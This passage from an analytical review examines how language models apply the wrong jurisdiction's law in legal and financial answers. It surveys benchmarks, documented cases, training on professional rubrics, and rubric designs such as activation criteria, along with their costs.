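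The other four models usually got one or two matches right on the questions they failed, so the program could evidently read many of those answers. Llama 3.3 chose the right Chinese conclusion 94.8% of the time when the question named China, but only 42.4% in the matching format. Its score for California fell less, from 97.4% to 77.8%. These results are better evidence that keeping jurisdictions apart is a separate ability. However, the matching questions draw heavily on facts that lead to different results in the three systems, so they may also be harder in other ways.

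A model may score highly in the second format without being able to distinguish the legal systems. If it is sure of the conclusion under Californian law, it can eliminate every option that gets California wrong, and may need to know little about German law.

### Citations and fine-tuning

Models did much worse at citing the law than at choosing the right conclusion. Yang and colleagues score citations with F1, which combines the share of a model's citations that are correct with the share of the answer key's citations that the model gives. If the answer key lists two provisions and a model cites one of them plus an irrelevant one, both shares are 50%, and so is the F1.

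With one jurisdiction named, GPT-5.6 scored 60.0% on citations and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.6%. In the matching format, GPT-5.6 scored 18.7% and Claude scored 51.5%. On a combined measure that credits citations only when the conclusion is also correct, Claude had the highest average across the three formats at 52.1%, while GPT-5.6 averaged 38.2%.

These scores probably understate how well models can support a conclusion. The filter had already required acceptable citations from three earlier models, so models could produce them, and the final scoring may have been stricter. A model can also lose points for citing a relevant provision that isn't in the answer key. Still, users need the source to check an answer, and a correct conclusion about a Californian rule would be hard to verify if the model cited German law.

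Yang and colleagues found that giving models passages from a search of the three legal collections sometimes improved their answers but did little to improve the combined measure. Fine-tuning small models on part of the benchmark worked better. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Citations improved substantially while accuracy stayed high, and some of the small models matched or beat much larger commercial ones on citations.

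That improvement may not extend to new areas of law. The researchers kept all questions about one set of facts in the same part of the data, so no model was tested on facts it had trained on. But each legal issue has seven sets of facts, so most issues probably appeared in both the training and the test data. A small model could have learned which provisions go with each of the 55 issues in each jurisdiction without getting better at separating legal systems in general. Holding out whole issues from training, such as everything on wills or dismissal, would test this.

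### Similar tests in finance and tax

In finance, the closest audit concerns a choice between sets of rules that can coexist in one country. In *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 304 questions that have one correct answer in conventional finance and another in Islamic finance. For example, a conventional lender may charge fees and interest on a late payment. Under the standards of AAOIFI, a body that sets rules for Islamic financial institutions, the penalty goes to charity and does not compound.

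Each question had four options, one correct and one incorrect for each system (conventional and Islamic), so the researchers could measure which system a model chose separately from whether it knew that system's rules. With no hint about the user, eleven of the models mostly chose conventional answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception, choosing Islamic answers 84% of the time. The researchers then added the sentence "I want a Shariah-compliant option".

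| Model | Islamic answers, no hint | Islamic answers, after the request | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.1% | 99.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 98.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% | 96.4% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.2% | 97.0% | 66.1% |

All four models would score nearly perfectly on a test that checked only which legal system they chose. A rubric could have the same flaw if it gave points for "applies the rules of the user's jurisdiction", because a judge model might accept an answer that named the right statute but misstated what it requires.

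Naming a city also changed the answers. Averaged across the models, "I live in Riyadh" raised the share of Islamic answers by 24 percentage points and "I live in Tehran" by 22. Cairo raised it by 16 points and Kuala Lumpur by 9, while London lowered it by 3. Iran's banks must follow Islamic rules, but Saudi Arabia also permits conventional banking, so a model that relied on the law should have responded more strongly to Tehran. Elbadry and colleagues interpret the results as the models responding to place names rather than using knowledge of what each country allows.

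The comparison with national law is imperfect because a customer in Kuala Lumpur can choose between the two systems but not which country's tax law applies. The "Western" answers also combine American, European and international rules, so the study cannot show whether a model's answers favor American finance over British.

Tax benchmarks usually fix the country in advance. *TaxPraBen* (2026) has about 7,300 items on Chinese tax practice, and *SteuerLLM* (2026) uses 115 questions from German university tax exams. They measure how well a model knows one country's tax law, but not whether it would apply that law to someone it doesn't cover. Four of the prompts in Wang and Suresh's study are about tax, and no one appears to have published a larger audit of which country's tax rules models assume, although applying the wrong country's rules can quickly cost the user money.

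### Documented cases

The few documented cases show that wrong-jurisdiction errors happen outside tests, but not how often or how much harm they cause. In 2024 a lawyer in Spain filed a criminal complaint that cited an article of Colombia's penal code. He told the Tribunal Superior de Justicia de Navarra (2024), the region's highest court, that an AI tool had supplied it, and asked the court to disregard the passage. The court considered whether he had acted in bad faith. According to a summary of the order, *El TSJ de Navarra decide no sancionar a un abogado* (2024), the court closed the matter without a penalty because the technology was new and he had apologized immediately.

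Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries, so it is a poor guide to which penal code applies. The article was real, so a check for invented citations might not have caught the error.

In SME Hub's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, an accountant in Canada describes a business owner who brought in a tax strategy from an AI tool. The strategy relied on US rules and would not have worked for a Canadian resident. The accountant noticed the problem before the client used the strategy.

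Surveys show that AI tax errors are common. The Logic reports that only 7% of Canadian accountants surveyed by Dext, which sells bookkeeping software, said they had not encountered a mistake from a public AI tool. That figure covers every kind of error, and Dext has a commercial interest in the subject.

Both documented cases involved someone with professional training, and the error was discovered early. Ordinary users are less likely to notice such an error. A tenant in Sydney who relies on a Californian deadline may lose the deposit and never learn that the rule came from another country. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare.

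## Whether one country's criteria become a target for everyone

Models often assume American law in English, and many published criteria state the law of a single place. It does not follow that training on those criteria changes the advice people get elsewhere. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Rubric authors come from few jurisdictions.
2. Many of their criteria are local.
3. Some training prompts do not say which jurisdiction applies.
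4. What a model learns on those prompts carries over to other users.
5. The same model serves users in many countries.

If all five premises are true, an accountant in Ohio could shape the tax advice a model gives in Munich without anyone choosing that result. Some of the premises have good evidence, but nobody seems to have tested carry-over directly.

### A break-even example

Suppose someone asks a model in training, "Can I deduct the cost of working from home?", without naming a country, and an American accountant wrote the rubric. An answer that employees generally cannot deduct these costs on a US federal return might score 0.9. An answer that explains how the rule varies and asks where the user works might score 0.6, because it covers the American rule in less detail. German employees can deduct €6 for each day they work at home, up to €1,260 a year, so the higher-scoring answer could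 cost a reader in Munich money.

If the model gives each answer four times in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.15. Each US-law answer then has an advantage of +1 and each of the others has −1, so training favors the US-law answer.

It would do so just as strongly if the scores were 0.61 and 0.60. If a share p of the group gives the US-law answer, the advantage formula reduces to:

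advantage of the US-law answer = √((1 − p) / p)

The scores cancel out, so only their order and the mix of answers matter.

The value to users is a separate calculation. Suppose the US-law answer is worth 0.9 to users who need US law and 0.1 to everyone else, while the answer that sets out the alternatives is worth 0.6 to all of them. If s is the share of users who need US law, the averages are:

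US-law answer: 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

Alternatives: 0.6

With 40% US users, the US-law answer averages 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42, below the other answer's 0.60. The two answers have equal averages when the share of US users, s, satisfies 0.1 + 0.8s = 0.6, which gives s = 62.5%. Below that share, training favors the US-law answer even though it is worse for users on average. The reward does not depend on s, so training favors the same answer whether 5% or 95% of users are American.

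Even when the average is above the break-even point, some users can lose a lot. With 70% US users, the US-law answer averages 0.66, but the other 30% get an answer worth 0.1 instead of one worth 0.6.

The break-even share depends heavily on the invented values. In general it is (a − n) / (h − n), where h is the US-law answer's value to US users, n is its value to other users, and a is the value of the answer with alternatives.

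| Assumption | Break-even US share |
|---|---|
| Original values | 62.5% |
| The US-law answer states that it applies only in the United States, so it is worth 0.3 elsewhere | 50% |
| Other countries have similar rules, so the US-law answer is worth 0.5 there | 25% |
| The answer with alternatives is vague and worth only 0.4 | 37.5% |
| The answer with alternatives is very clear and worth 0.8 | 87.5% |

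The conflict disappears when the prompt names the jurisdiction and the rubric applies that jurisdiction's law.

| Prompt | US-law answer | German-law answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I work from home in Ohio" (US rubric) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "I work from home in Munich" (German rubric) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each number is now both the score and the value to the person asking. Training favors US law for the first prompt and German law for the second, and the share of US users no longer affects which law it favors.

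The example also assumes that setting out alternatives lowers an answer's score. If the rubric did not penalize mentioning foreign rules and answers could be as long as necessary, an answer could give the American rule in full, add the German one, and still score 0.9. Training would then not favor the narrower answer.

### Where the rubrics come from

There is strong evidence that a given rubric set tends to reflect few legal systems. Every author of PLawBench, for example, had passed China's legal exam, although Akyürek and colleagues do not report where PRBench's authors qualified. The evidence that most sets reflect the same legal system is weaker.

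Language models now write some rubrics too. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which models wrote 2,800 legal questions with rubrics, using court opinions and other documents from Pile of Law. That collection is largely but not entirely American, and the system's instructions use a question about Austrian copyright law as an example. Like rubrics that models write from reference answers, these probably take on the jurisdiction of their source material.

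The New Hampshire and PLawBench rubrics strongly support the premise that many legal criteria are local. The evidence is weaker for finance, where criteria on tax and advisers' duties are often local but the bank's rubric was mostly portable. No one has published a count of local criteria across a whole rubric set.

### Training prompts that name no place

Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their question writers to hint at the jurisdiction, which counts against the premise that prompts leave it out. But a hint can be weak, as with the bank's question, and other developers have deliberately copied the vagueness. The *Autodata* instructions describe PRBench's questions as "jurisdictionally fuzzy". Under these instructions, the model must write similar questions by inventing a client with a realistic problem and including a jurisdiction only "if relevant".

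The rubric still tests the law in the source document, which the model is not given during training. If the question doesn't name the jurisdiction, the model can meet the local criteria only by guessing which legal system the document came from.

The system's quality check could make guessing that American rules apply more successful. Before accepting a question, the system has a small model answer it five times and a much larger one answer it three times. The judge tends to send the question back for revision if the small model scores near zero on every attempt, because a model can't learn from identical scores. Suppose one question comes from an Ohio case and another from an Austrian case, and neither names the place. If the small model applies American law to both, it will probably earn some points on the first and almost none on the second, so the Austrian question is more likely to fail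 the check. This is an inference from how the system works. Kulikov and colleagues accepted 2,800 questions from 7,800 documents, but their published totals do not show which countries the rejected questions came from.

There is therefore reasonably good evidence that such prompts exist. The size of any effect depends on their share of the training data, which is unknown.

### LexReward and other training on legal and financial rubrics

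The most detailed account of reinforcement learning on legal criteria, *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), concerns Chinese law. It divides the quality of a legal answer into three dimensions. "Element" covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision. "Chain" covers whether the reasoning is complete, correct, in order and free of repetition. "Style" covers wording and sentence structure.

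Much of Chain would carry over to other countries, but Element is more mixed. Its judge model gives the highest marks for statutes when an answer includes the law's name, the article number and the content of the rule, a standard that suits codified law better than case law. The judge's instructions do not name a country, and it is not given a reference answer, so it has to determine on its own which law applies.

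Style turns local custom into arithmetic. It compares an answer with 1,000 real Chinese judgments on five features, including how often it uses conjunctions and how long its sentences are. Sentences in the judgments average 64.7 characters, with a standard deviation of 45.3. Suppose a model explains a tenant's rights in sentences that average 40 characters, with a standard deviation of 30. The distance from the judgments is:

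√((64.7 − 40)² + (45.3 − 30)²) = 29.1

Cai and colleagues divide this by 26.06 to put the features on a common scale, which gives 1.11. The Style reward is minus the average of the five results, so sentence length alone lowers it by about 0.22. A tenant in Chengdu might well prefer the shorter sentences. The standard comes from court judgments, so it may not suit an adviser even within China.

The researchers used most of these scores to rank pairs of answers, not directly as rewards. They then trained reward models to predict which answer in a pair ranked higher. During reinforcement learning, a reward model produces a single number without using the rubric, so a reviewer could no longer find a local criterion at that stage by reading a list.

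Cai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its average on the Element tests rose from 60.62 after ordinary fine-tuning to 66.66 after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 56.7% at predicting prison terms and from 81.8% to 89.8% at financial calculations. Style rose from 7.32 to 8.54 out of 10, while Chain barely moved, from 55.99 to 56.40. All the tests were on Chinese law, and Cai and colleagues state that other languages and legal systems remain untested.

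PRBench has also become training material. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of its legal tasks and 269 of its finance tasks, and tested the results on tasks they had held back. (They rescaled the rewards so that the worst possible answer scores 0 and the best scores 1. This shifts and stretches all scores for a question equally, so the advantages stay the same.)

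| Training material | Law covered | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exam questions and judgments, Element tests | Chinese | 60.62 | 66.66 |
| PRBench legal tasks | Mixed | 0.30 | Up to 0.43 |
| PRBench finance tasks | Mixed | 0.23 | Up to 0.46 |
| Model-written questions from Pile of Law | Largely American | 0.280 | 0.441 |

In the last row, Kulikov and colleagues trained the even smaller Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on PRBench's 500 legal tasks. The training raised its score above 0.404, the score of a model about a hundred times its size that had not had this training. The rows use different scales, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

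These gains are large for so little data, which makes it more plausible that a modest rubric set could change how a model answers. But the PRBench scores combine all jurisdictions, so the models may have improved only on American questions.

The answers in Plesner and colleagues' runs also became much longer, rising from an average of about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900 in both, close to the 5,000-token limit. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. Plesner and colleagues do not determine how much of the extra length was useful. In the break-even example, a longer answer has room for several countries' rules, but once answers reach the limit, every sentence on German law displaces one that might earn points under an American rubric.

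Other experiments add little about jurisdiction. *FinanceHarness* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points from training a financial research agent on 172 machine-made tasks. Bansal and colleagues improved document retrieval by up to 6%, but they used general-knowledge questions. *LegalEvolver* (2026) adds a rubric reward to the training of an agent that predicts statutory articles, charges and prison terms, a standard task in Chinese legal AI. The agent receives no rubric reward unless it searches at least one of its legal databases.

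### Whether the effect carries over to other users

No published study appears to have measured a model's default jurisdiction before and after training on rubrics. The training studies compare scores but not defaults. Wang and Suresh's audit measured defaults, but in finished models whose training histories are mostly secret.

If an American accountant and a worker in Munich type the same English question, and the system adds nothing about either of them, the model receives identical text. Training that makes a US-law answer more likely for one necessarily makes it more likely for the other. The effect is less certain if the worker writes in German, mentions euros, or asks about a different deduction, because it then depends on how far the model generalizes from its training prompts.

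Gains on held-out tasks show that models generalize from rubrics, but they don't show which parts of an answer generalize. A model could learn to ask more questions and check its arithmetic, which would help users everywhere. It could also learn that questions that don't name a country are usually American. Either habit would raise its score on an American test set.

The best evidence across jurisdictions concerns the first kind of learning. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, with ten passages for each question. Half of the time, they removed the passage with the answer and every other passage on its topic, so that the right response was to say the evidence was insufficient. They built 1,220 pairs of better and worse responses from the models' answers.

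They trained reward models mainly on these Victorian pairs and then tested them on American material. Accuracy at picking the better answer rose by 16.2 percentage points on questions about US housing statutes. The reward models had learned from the Victorian criminal cases to prefer answers that stick to the supplied passages and to accept a refusal when the passages don't contain the answer, but they had not learned American housing law.

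Training on general pairs with no legal content also improved the judgments on Victorian law, so the skill is probably not specific to law. The passages also specify which law to use, unlike a prompt that names no jurisdiction. Franzone and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that portable habits transfer, but they did not test whether a Victorian rule would appear in an answer to an American.

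A model trained on one country's criteria will almost certainly apply them to identical prompts from other countries, and could plausibly apply them to similar prompts in the same language. Any effect across languages is speculative, and its size is unknown in every case.

### One model for many countries

The least controversial premise is that the same model serves many countries. Large developers sell one model, or a few sizes of it, almost everywhere, and real questions come from many places. Ceron and colleagues' collection includes one about value-added tax in the Philippines and another about a 17-year-old in the UK who refuses lifesaving treatment.

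Both of those questions name the country, so they would not trigger a default. The exposure is also smaller than the total number of users suggests. Ceron and colleagues classified more than 1.8 million real prompts and found that about 40% sought information. Of those, about 7.4% concerned economics and finance and 2.3% concerned law. Together, the two subjects made up roughly 4% of all prompts (0.40 × 9.7%), and only some of these depend on jurisdiction without naming it. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be many answers.

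The same model can receive different text in different places. A chat service may know the user's location from account data or earlier conversations, a possibility Akyürek and colleagues also raise. If the service passes that information to the model, the jurisdiction is no longer unspecified.

### Other causes of American defaults

American defaults are older than rubric rewards. Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that fell back on American rules in Wang and Suresh's audit, and Meta released it in July 2024, about a year before rubric rewards became a general training method. The Chinese-built models also fell back on American rules in English, so American rubric writers probably don't explain the whole pattern.

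Pretraining text is a better explanation. The United States publishes an enormous amount of law and commentary in English, so an English sentence about unemployment insurance or tax brackets is more likely to be about America than about Ireland. The same explanation works for Chinese, where most such text concerns mainland China. These imbalances would affect models from any developer.

General human feedback is another candidate. Before rubrics, developers mostly trained models on people's choices between two answers, and those people also came from particular places. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang compared models before and after this training and found that it created disparities between English dialects and between the opinions of different countries, although it improved performance in several languages.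 The models are now old and the tests did not cover legal rules, but the study showed that preferences collected from some people can change a model for others.

Given these explanations, rubrics probably did not create the default, but they may still strengthen it. If seven of eight answers in a group already use American law, an American rubric gives each of them an advantage of only √(1/7) = +0.38, while the one answer that sets out alternatives gets −2.65. Training would therefore reinforce each American answer only slightly but strongly discourage the one that sets out alternatives. A rubric that awarded points for asking where the user lives would have the opposite effect. Because the model starts with a strong default, its behavior after training is poor evidence of the rubrics' effect unless someone also measured it before training.

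### Chinese rubrics and the case for several targets

The amount of work on Chinese law counts against the idea of a single target for everyone. In addition to *LexReward* and PLawBench, there is *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), which already uses PLawBench's rubrics for reinforcement learning, as Shi and colleagues intended. A model trained mostly on such material might apply Chinese law when a question doesn't name a jurisdiction, at least if the question is in Chinese.

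The cost of grading is unlikely to prevent other countries from doing the same. Plesner and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B with inexpensive judge models worked about as well as training it with the best judges they tried. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, one of the inexpensive judges, and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which they used only to check results. The professionals' time would still be expensive, and someone would have to find them in each country.

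A developer might also combine several countries' rubrics in one model, but the result would not necessarily be a fair compromise. In a version of the break-even example, every group has four US-law answers and four that set out alternatives. American rubrics grade some of the unspecified prompts, and rubrics from elsewhere, which give the US-law answer 0.1, grade the rest. The US-law answer has a higher average score than the alternative only if American rubrics grade more than 62.5% of the prompts. But each group gives the US-law answer an advantage of +1 or −1, however large the gap in scores, so training favors that answer as soon as American rubrics grade more than half.

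The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn from it. The risk is that several defaults emerge, each reflecting a jurisdiction with a large supply of rubrics and tied to a language or a developer's models. This would serve users in China better than a single American target would, but it would do little for someone writing in English from New Zealand or in Chinese from Toronto.

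### Strong scores when the user names the place

One country's rubrics might seem to pose little risk to models that know several legal systems well. *DLawBench* (2026) tests multi-turn legal consultations and ranks models separately on Chinese and US law. GPT-5.5, from an American developer, leads the Chinese-law ranking with 0.612 for resolving the legal issues, ahead of the best Chinese-built model, Kimi K2.6, at 0.500. The near-perfect scores that Yang and colleagues report on questions with a named jurisdiction are also more impressive than they look, because some of the wrong options were deliberately written by swapping one jurisdiction's rules for another's.

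This objection is largely right. A strong model will usually apply German law when a German user mentions Germany, and the break-even example gives no reason to expect rubrics to change that. But the objection doesn't cover prompts that name no country, because a model that can explain German tax law thoroughly can still treat a question in English as one about America.

Naming the governing law does not always prevent the error either. *RCBSF* (2026), a system that revises contracts, draws mainly on American contract data. In one published failure, it received a contract under German law and recommended a clause confirming that the parties had exchanged consideration, which German law does not require. The clause would probably have been harmless, and one example cannot show how often this happens. But it suggests that a model can apply the right country's law in an examination and still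 follow another country's drafting habits in a document.

### Standards that are meant to be international

Some criteria should become a target for users in many countries. More than 140 jurisdictions require IFRS for most listed companies, so an accountant in London, Toronto or Nairobi could write the same criterion against LIFO. Spreading that answer through training serves the standard's intended purpose. The break-even calculation should then use the share of users whose companies report under IFRS, which may be far higher than the share who live in the rubric author's country.

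Even under IFRS, a whole rubric can't be reused across countries, because IFRS does not cover every company or determine how much tax a company owes. It also lets a company choose whether to carry an investment property at cost or at fair value, so the criterion "reports the building at fair value" would wrongly penalize a company that had chosen cost.

The United Nations convention on international sales of goods is a comparable example from contract law. Both the United States and Germany have joined it, and it normally applies when a business in one member country sells to a business in another, unless they exclude it. Suppose a seller in Ohio promises by telephone to keep an offer open until Friday. The convention binds the seller to that promise if the buyer is in Munich, but if the buyer is also in Ohio, the Uniform Commercial Code generally requires the promise to be in a signed writing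 to be binding. A criterion based on the convention would therefore be right for both parties to the international sale, but wrong for two companies in Ohio.

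## Ways to keep a criterion tied to its jurisdiction, and their cost

The criterion "gives the landlord's deadline for returning the deposit as 21 days" is right for a tenant in California and wrong for one in Sydney. Rubric writers can stop such a criterion from rewarding the wrong answer in several ways, but each prevents a different error.

| Design | Error it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
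| Name the jurisdiction in every prompt | The model has to guess whose law the rubric's author had in mind | The model gets no practice with users who name no place |
| Reward a clarifying question or a stated scope | The model silently applies one country's law | The rule it gives may still be wrong, and it may ask too often |
| Subtract points for foreign law | The model gives a foreign rule that the author expected | Foreign rules that the author did not expect |
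| Have a professional licensed in that place review the criteria | The rubric misstates local law | Prompts that leave the place out |
| Grade the same facts under several laws | The model learns one answer for each set of facts | Legal issues that exist in only one place |

### Naming the place or asking for it

Adding a place to a prompt takes almost no work, and PRBench already encouraged its prompt writers to hint at one. A developer who also wants to train the model on prompts without a place could write three versions of each question. In the first, the user names the place. In the second, the place appears only in account data that the service passes to the model, and in the third it is missing. The model should apply the local rule in the first two versions, and in the third it should ask for the place or state the scope of its answer.

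Wang and Suresh recommend much the same behavior. If the user names a jurisdiction, the model should keep to it. If not, it should ask, or briefly warn that the rules vary. A model that answers for one country before it knows the user's location should say so at the start. They have not yet tested whether these measures help users.

A rubric that grades only the model's first reply can reward it for asking "Where is the home?" but cannot check how it uses the answer, so a model could learn to ask and then give the California deadline regardless. Grading the whole conversation fixes this, but a person or another model has to play the tenant. Vals AI used GPT-5 as the tenant in its legal-aid test.

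### Penalties, local reviewers and matched facts

When a model drafts a legal document, PLawBench deducts ten points for each error in a provision the document cites, such as a wrong article number, misstated content or a provision no longer in force. This covers foreign law without requiring the rubric's author to predict which country's law the model will use. However, the judge model has to know the law well enough to notice the error, and an answer can avoid the penalty by citing no provisions.

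A narrow penalty, such as "tells this tenant that the deadline is 21 days", is easier to grade but catches only one mistake. The words "this tenant" keep the penalty from applying to an answer that mentions California's deadline only as a comparison. Penalties are probably best as a supplement, since Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from negative criteria in their medical experiment.

Local review addresses errors in the rubric itself. Yang and colleagues assigned reviewers by their expertise in the jurisdiction and settled disagreements by consulting official legal sources. A license would be stronger evidence that a reviewer knows the local rules, although it does not guarantee knowledge of every field. Even a good local reviewer may not notice that a prompt names no place, because the answer seems obvious to someone who practices there.

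Yang and colleagues also show how to prepare the same facts for several legal systems. They kept lists of words that would reveal a particular system and removed questions that contained them. For each legal issue, they wrote at least three templates for plausible errors. The method would suit rubrics as well as multiple-choice questions. If a developer changes only the city in a question, from Munich to Los Angeles to Chengdu, a model can do well on all three versions only by paying attention to the place.

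Each jurisdiction's correct rule can then be used as a negative criterion for the other two, but someone first has to check that the rules differ. Germany and China both have a three-year limitation period for ordinary contract claims, so a penalty for "the Chinese period of three years" would mark down a correct German answer. Matched facts also work only for issues that exist in every system. A question about an American 529 education account, for example, has no direct German version.

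### LexRubric's standards for missing information

The designs above need a rule for when a model should ask, and *LexRubric*, the Chinese benchmark from June 2026, has one. Before writing any rubrics, its legal experts agreed on eight standards covering emergency procedures, information seeking, cross-jurisdiction adaptation, legal documents, communication with different users, uncertainty, depth of reasoning, and ethics and safety.

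The paper's Appendix C sets out levels for information seeking and cross-jurisdiction adaptation. Information seeking "distinguishes cases with sufficient context from cases with missing key information". For cross-jurisdiction adaptation, the applicable legal context may be "explicit, legally important but unspecified, or irrelevant to the task", and the model should avoid "unsupported jurisdictional assumptions". The criteria in this table are invented to show how the levels could apply to a tenant.

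| Standard | Level | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Sufficient context | Answers without asking for facts the tenant has already given |
| Information seeking | Missing key information | Asks when the tenancy ended |
| Cross-jurisdiction adaptation | Explicit | Applies the deadline of the place the tenant named |
| Cross-jurisdiction adaptation | Important but unspecified | Asks where the home is, or says which place the answer covers |
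| Cross-jurisdiction adaptation | Irrelevant | Corrects the spelling in a letter without asking for a location |

The experts started with more than 50,000 real legal queries and selected 622 for annotation. They also wrote 250 questions in the style of China's judicial exam. After quality control, the benchmark had 649 tasks (473 consultations and 176 exam questions) and 12,337 criteria. Every annotator had passed the national legal qualification exam. Three annotators worked separately on each task, and the team then merged their rubrics.

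The team then had three Qwen3 models of different sizes answer every question. If a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one, or the rubric could not separate good answers from bad, the team used an AI-assisted workflow to look for defects, and experts approved any changes. This check can expose vague criteria, but the three models could still rank in the expected order under a rubric that states the wrong jurisdiction's law.

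The main judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with human experts on 79.4% of criteria (Cohen's kappa of 0.59), about the same as PRBench's judge. Kimi K2.6 scored 75.2% overall and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 75.1%, a statistical tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.2 56.4%. On the 117 hardest tasks, the best score was 51.3%.

These results don't show which models handle a missing jurisdiction well. *LexRubric* reports scores for six broad dimensions, such as legal accuracy and completeness, but not for the eight standards. The only category that mentions cross-border work has 20 tasks and also covers intellectual property and data technology. The cross-jurisdiction standard is therefore a useful design with little published evidence to support it.

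One of the benchmark's criteria also shows how a rule that suits one question could do harm on another. In a case about counterfeit cigarettes, the criterion gives seven points for concluding that two people did not commit a particular trademark offense, and no credit for an "if, then" conclusion. That makes sense when the facts settle the matter, but on a question that doesn't specify a jurisdiction, the same wording would penalize "if you rent in California, the deadline is 21 days".

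### Activation criteria

A rubric can build conditions into the scoring instead of banning them. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* describes one such method, GEAR. In one of the paper's medical examples, the penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy depends on whether the patient is pregnant. An ordinary weighted sum counts each criterion separately, without such links.

GEAR links a "parent" criterion to a "child" criterion whose points depend on it. The judge model first gives every criterion a score p between 0 and 1. The method then adjusts the child's score:

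q(child) = p(child) × [q(parent) + (1 − q(parent)) × λ]

A criterion without a parent keeps its original score, so q = p. A child with several parents gets one bracket for each. λ is the share of the child's score that remains if the parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link, so a child with an activation parent scores 0 when the condition is absent. The reward is the sum of points × q, divided by the total positive points.

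Suppose a tenant asks, "How long can my landlord keep my deposit?" without saying where the home is. The original local criterion gives ten points for "21 days". The rewritten rubric gives those points only if the answer says that the deadline is California's. Suppose also that there are two answers to grade. One says only that the landlord has 21 days, and the other says that the deadline depends on the place and asks for the home's location.

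| Criterion | Points | Judge's score: deadline only | Judge's score: question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the deadline is California's (activates the next criterion) | +5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gives the deadline as 21 days | +10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Asks where the home is | +5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Reward from an ordinary sum** | | 0.525 | 0.250 |
| **Reward with activation** | | 0.075 | 0.250 |

For the first answer, the adjusted score for the deadline is 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the reward is (5 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0) / 20 = 0.075. An ordinary sum would train the model to give the unexplained deadline. Activation reverses the ranking, so training favors asking the question. An answer that gave California's deadline, labeled it and asked about the home would score higher than both under either method.

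This version works only when the prompt doesn't name a place. If the tenant had mentioned Sydney, an answer could still earn full points by accurately describing Californian law. The condition would then have to be "the home is in California", which the judge can check against the tenant's message. One rubric could include rules for several places and apply only those for the relevant place.

The denominator includes the points for inactive criteria, so if a rubric had ten points for California's rule, ten for New South Wales's and nothing else, a perfect answer would score only 0.5. The advantages in GRPO would not change, but a benchmark's average would be misleading. The condition also has to identify the governing law, not just the user's address. For the product manager in San Diego with a Florida contract, "lives in California" would activate criteria covering only half of what she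 needs to know.

Published results for linked criteria in general are encouraging. Researchers trained models on 200 PLawBench case-analysis questions and tested them on another 50. "All-or-nothing" uses the same links but cancels a child criterion completely when its parent fails.

| Model | Ordinary sum | All-or-nothing | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |
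| Qwen3-30B-A3B (one run) | 71.2 | 68.1 | 78.3 |

The gain was similar when Gemini graded the two smaller models with PLawBench's own evaluation prompt. But these results are only weak evidence about activation. Qwen3-8B, which drew the links, was instructed to use activation criteria "rarely" for PLawBench and to treat the usual criteria (conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes) as core requirements. Most of the improvement probably came from prerequisites, such as giving less credit for reasoning when the summary of the facts is wrong. All the questions were on Chinese law, so no link was needed to select between jurisdictions.

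Rubric writers can also get part of the benefit without new software by writing each condition into the child criterion and keeping the ordinary sum. The tenant criterion would then be "gives the deadline as 21 days and says that this applies in California". This method raised the average across three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

Either approach depends on finding the right conditions. Human reviewers checked 180 links and found 91.7% valid, but they did not measure how many links were missing. For local criteria, a missing link is more serious than an invalid one, because the criterion then applies in every jurisdiction.

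### What twenty jurisdictions would cost

Each expert in *LexRubric* earned between $44.10 and $73.50 per task. With three experts on each of 872 tasks, the total was about $154,000, or $177 per task. At that price, 500 tasks in each of 20 jurisdictions (10,000 tasks) would cost $1.77 million.

| Assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| $177 per task | $1.77 million |
| $237 per task, to allow for tasks dropped in quality control | $2.37 million |
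| $177 per task, with a third of the work shared by all 20 jurisdictions | $1.21 million |
| Three hours per task at $400 an hour | $12 million |
| $177 per task in all 160 places that PRBench covers | $14.2 million |

The $237 comes from dividing the same $154,000 by the 649 tasks in the final benchmark. The $12 million estimate combines the average writing time for PLawBench with the rate that recruiters advertise for American attorneys. It does not include a second reviewer. Pay is therefore a much larger source of uncertainty than the number of discarded tasks.

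Financial tasks with many documents take longer to build. In *FinEvo-Bench*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report spending about 1,200 person-hours on 20 kinds of recurring work, such as calculating an insurance payout or assessing a fund. Each kind has six cases, so the average is ten hours per case, including assembling the 775 input files. At that rate, ten thousand cases would take 100,000 hours, or about 55 people working for a year.

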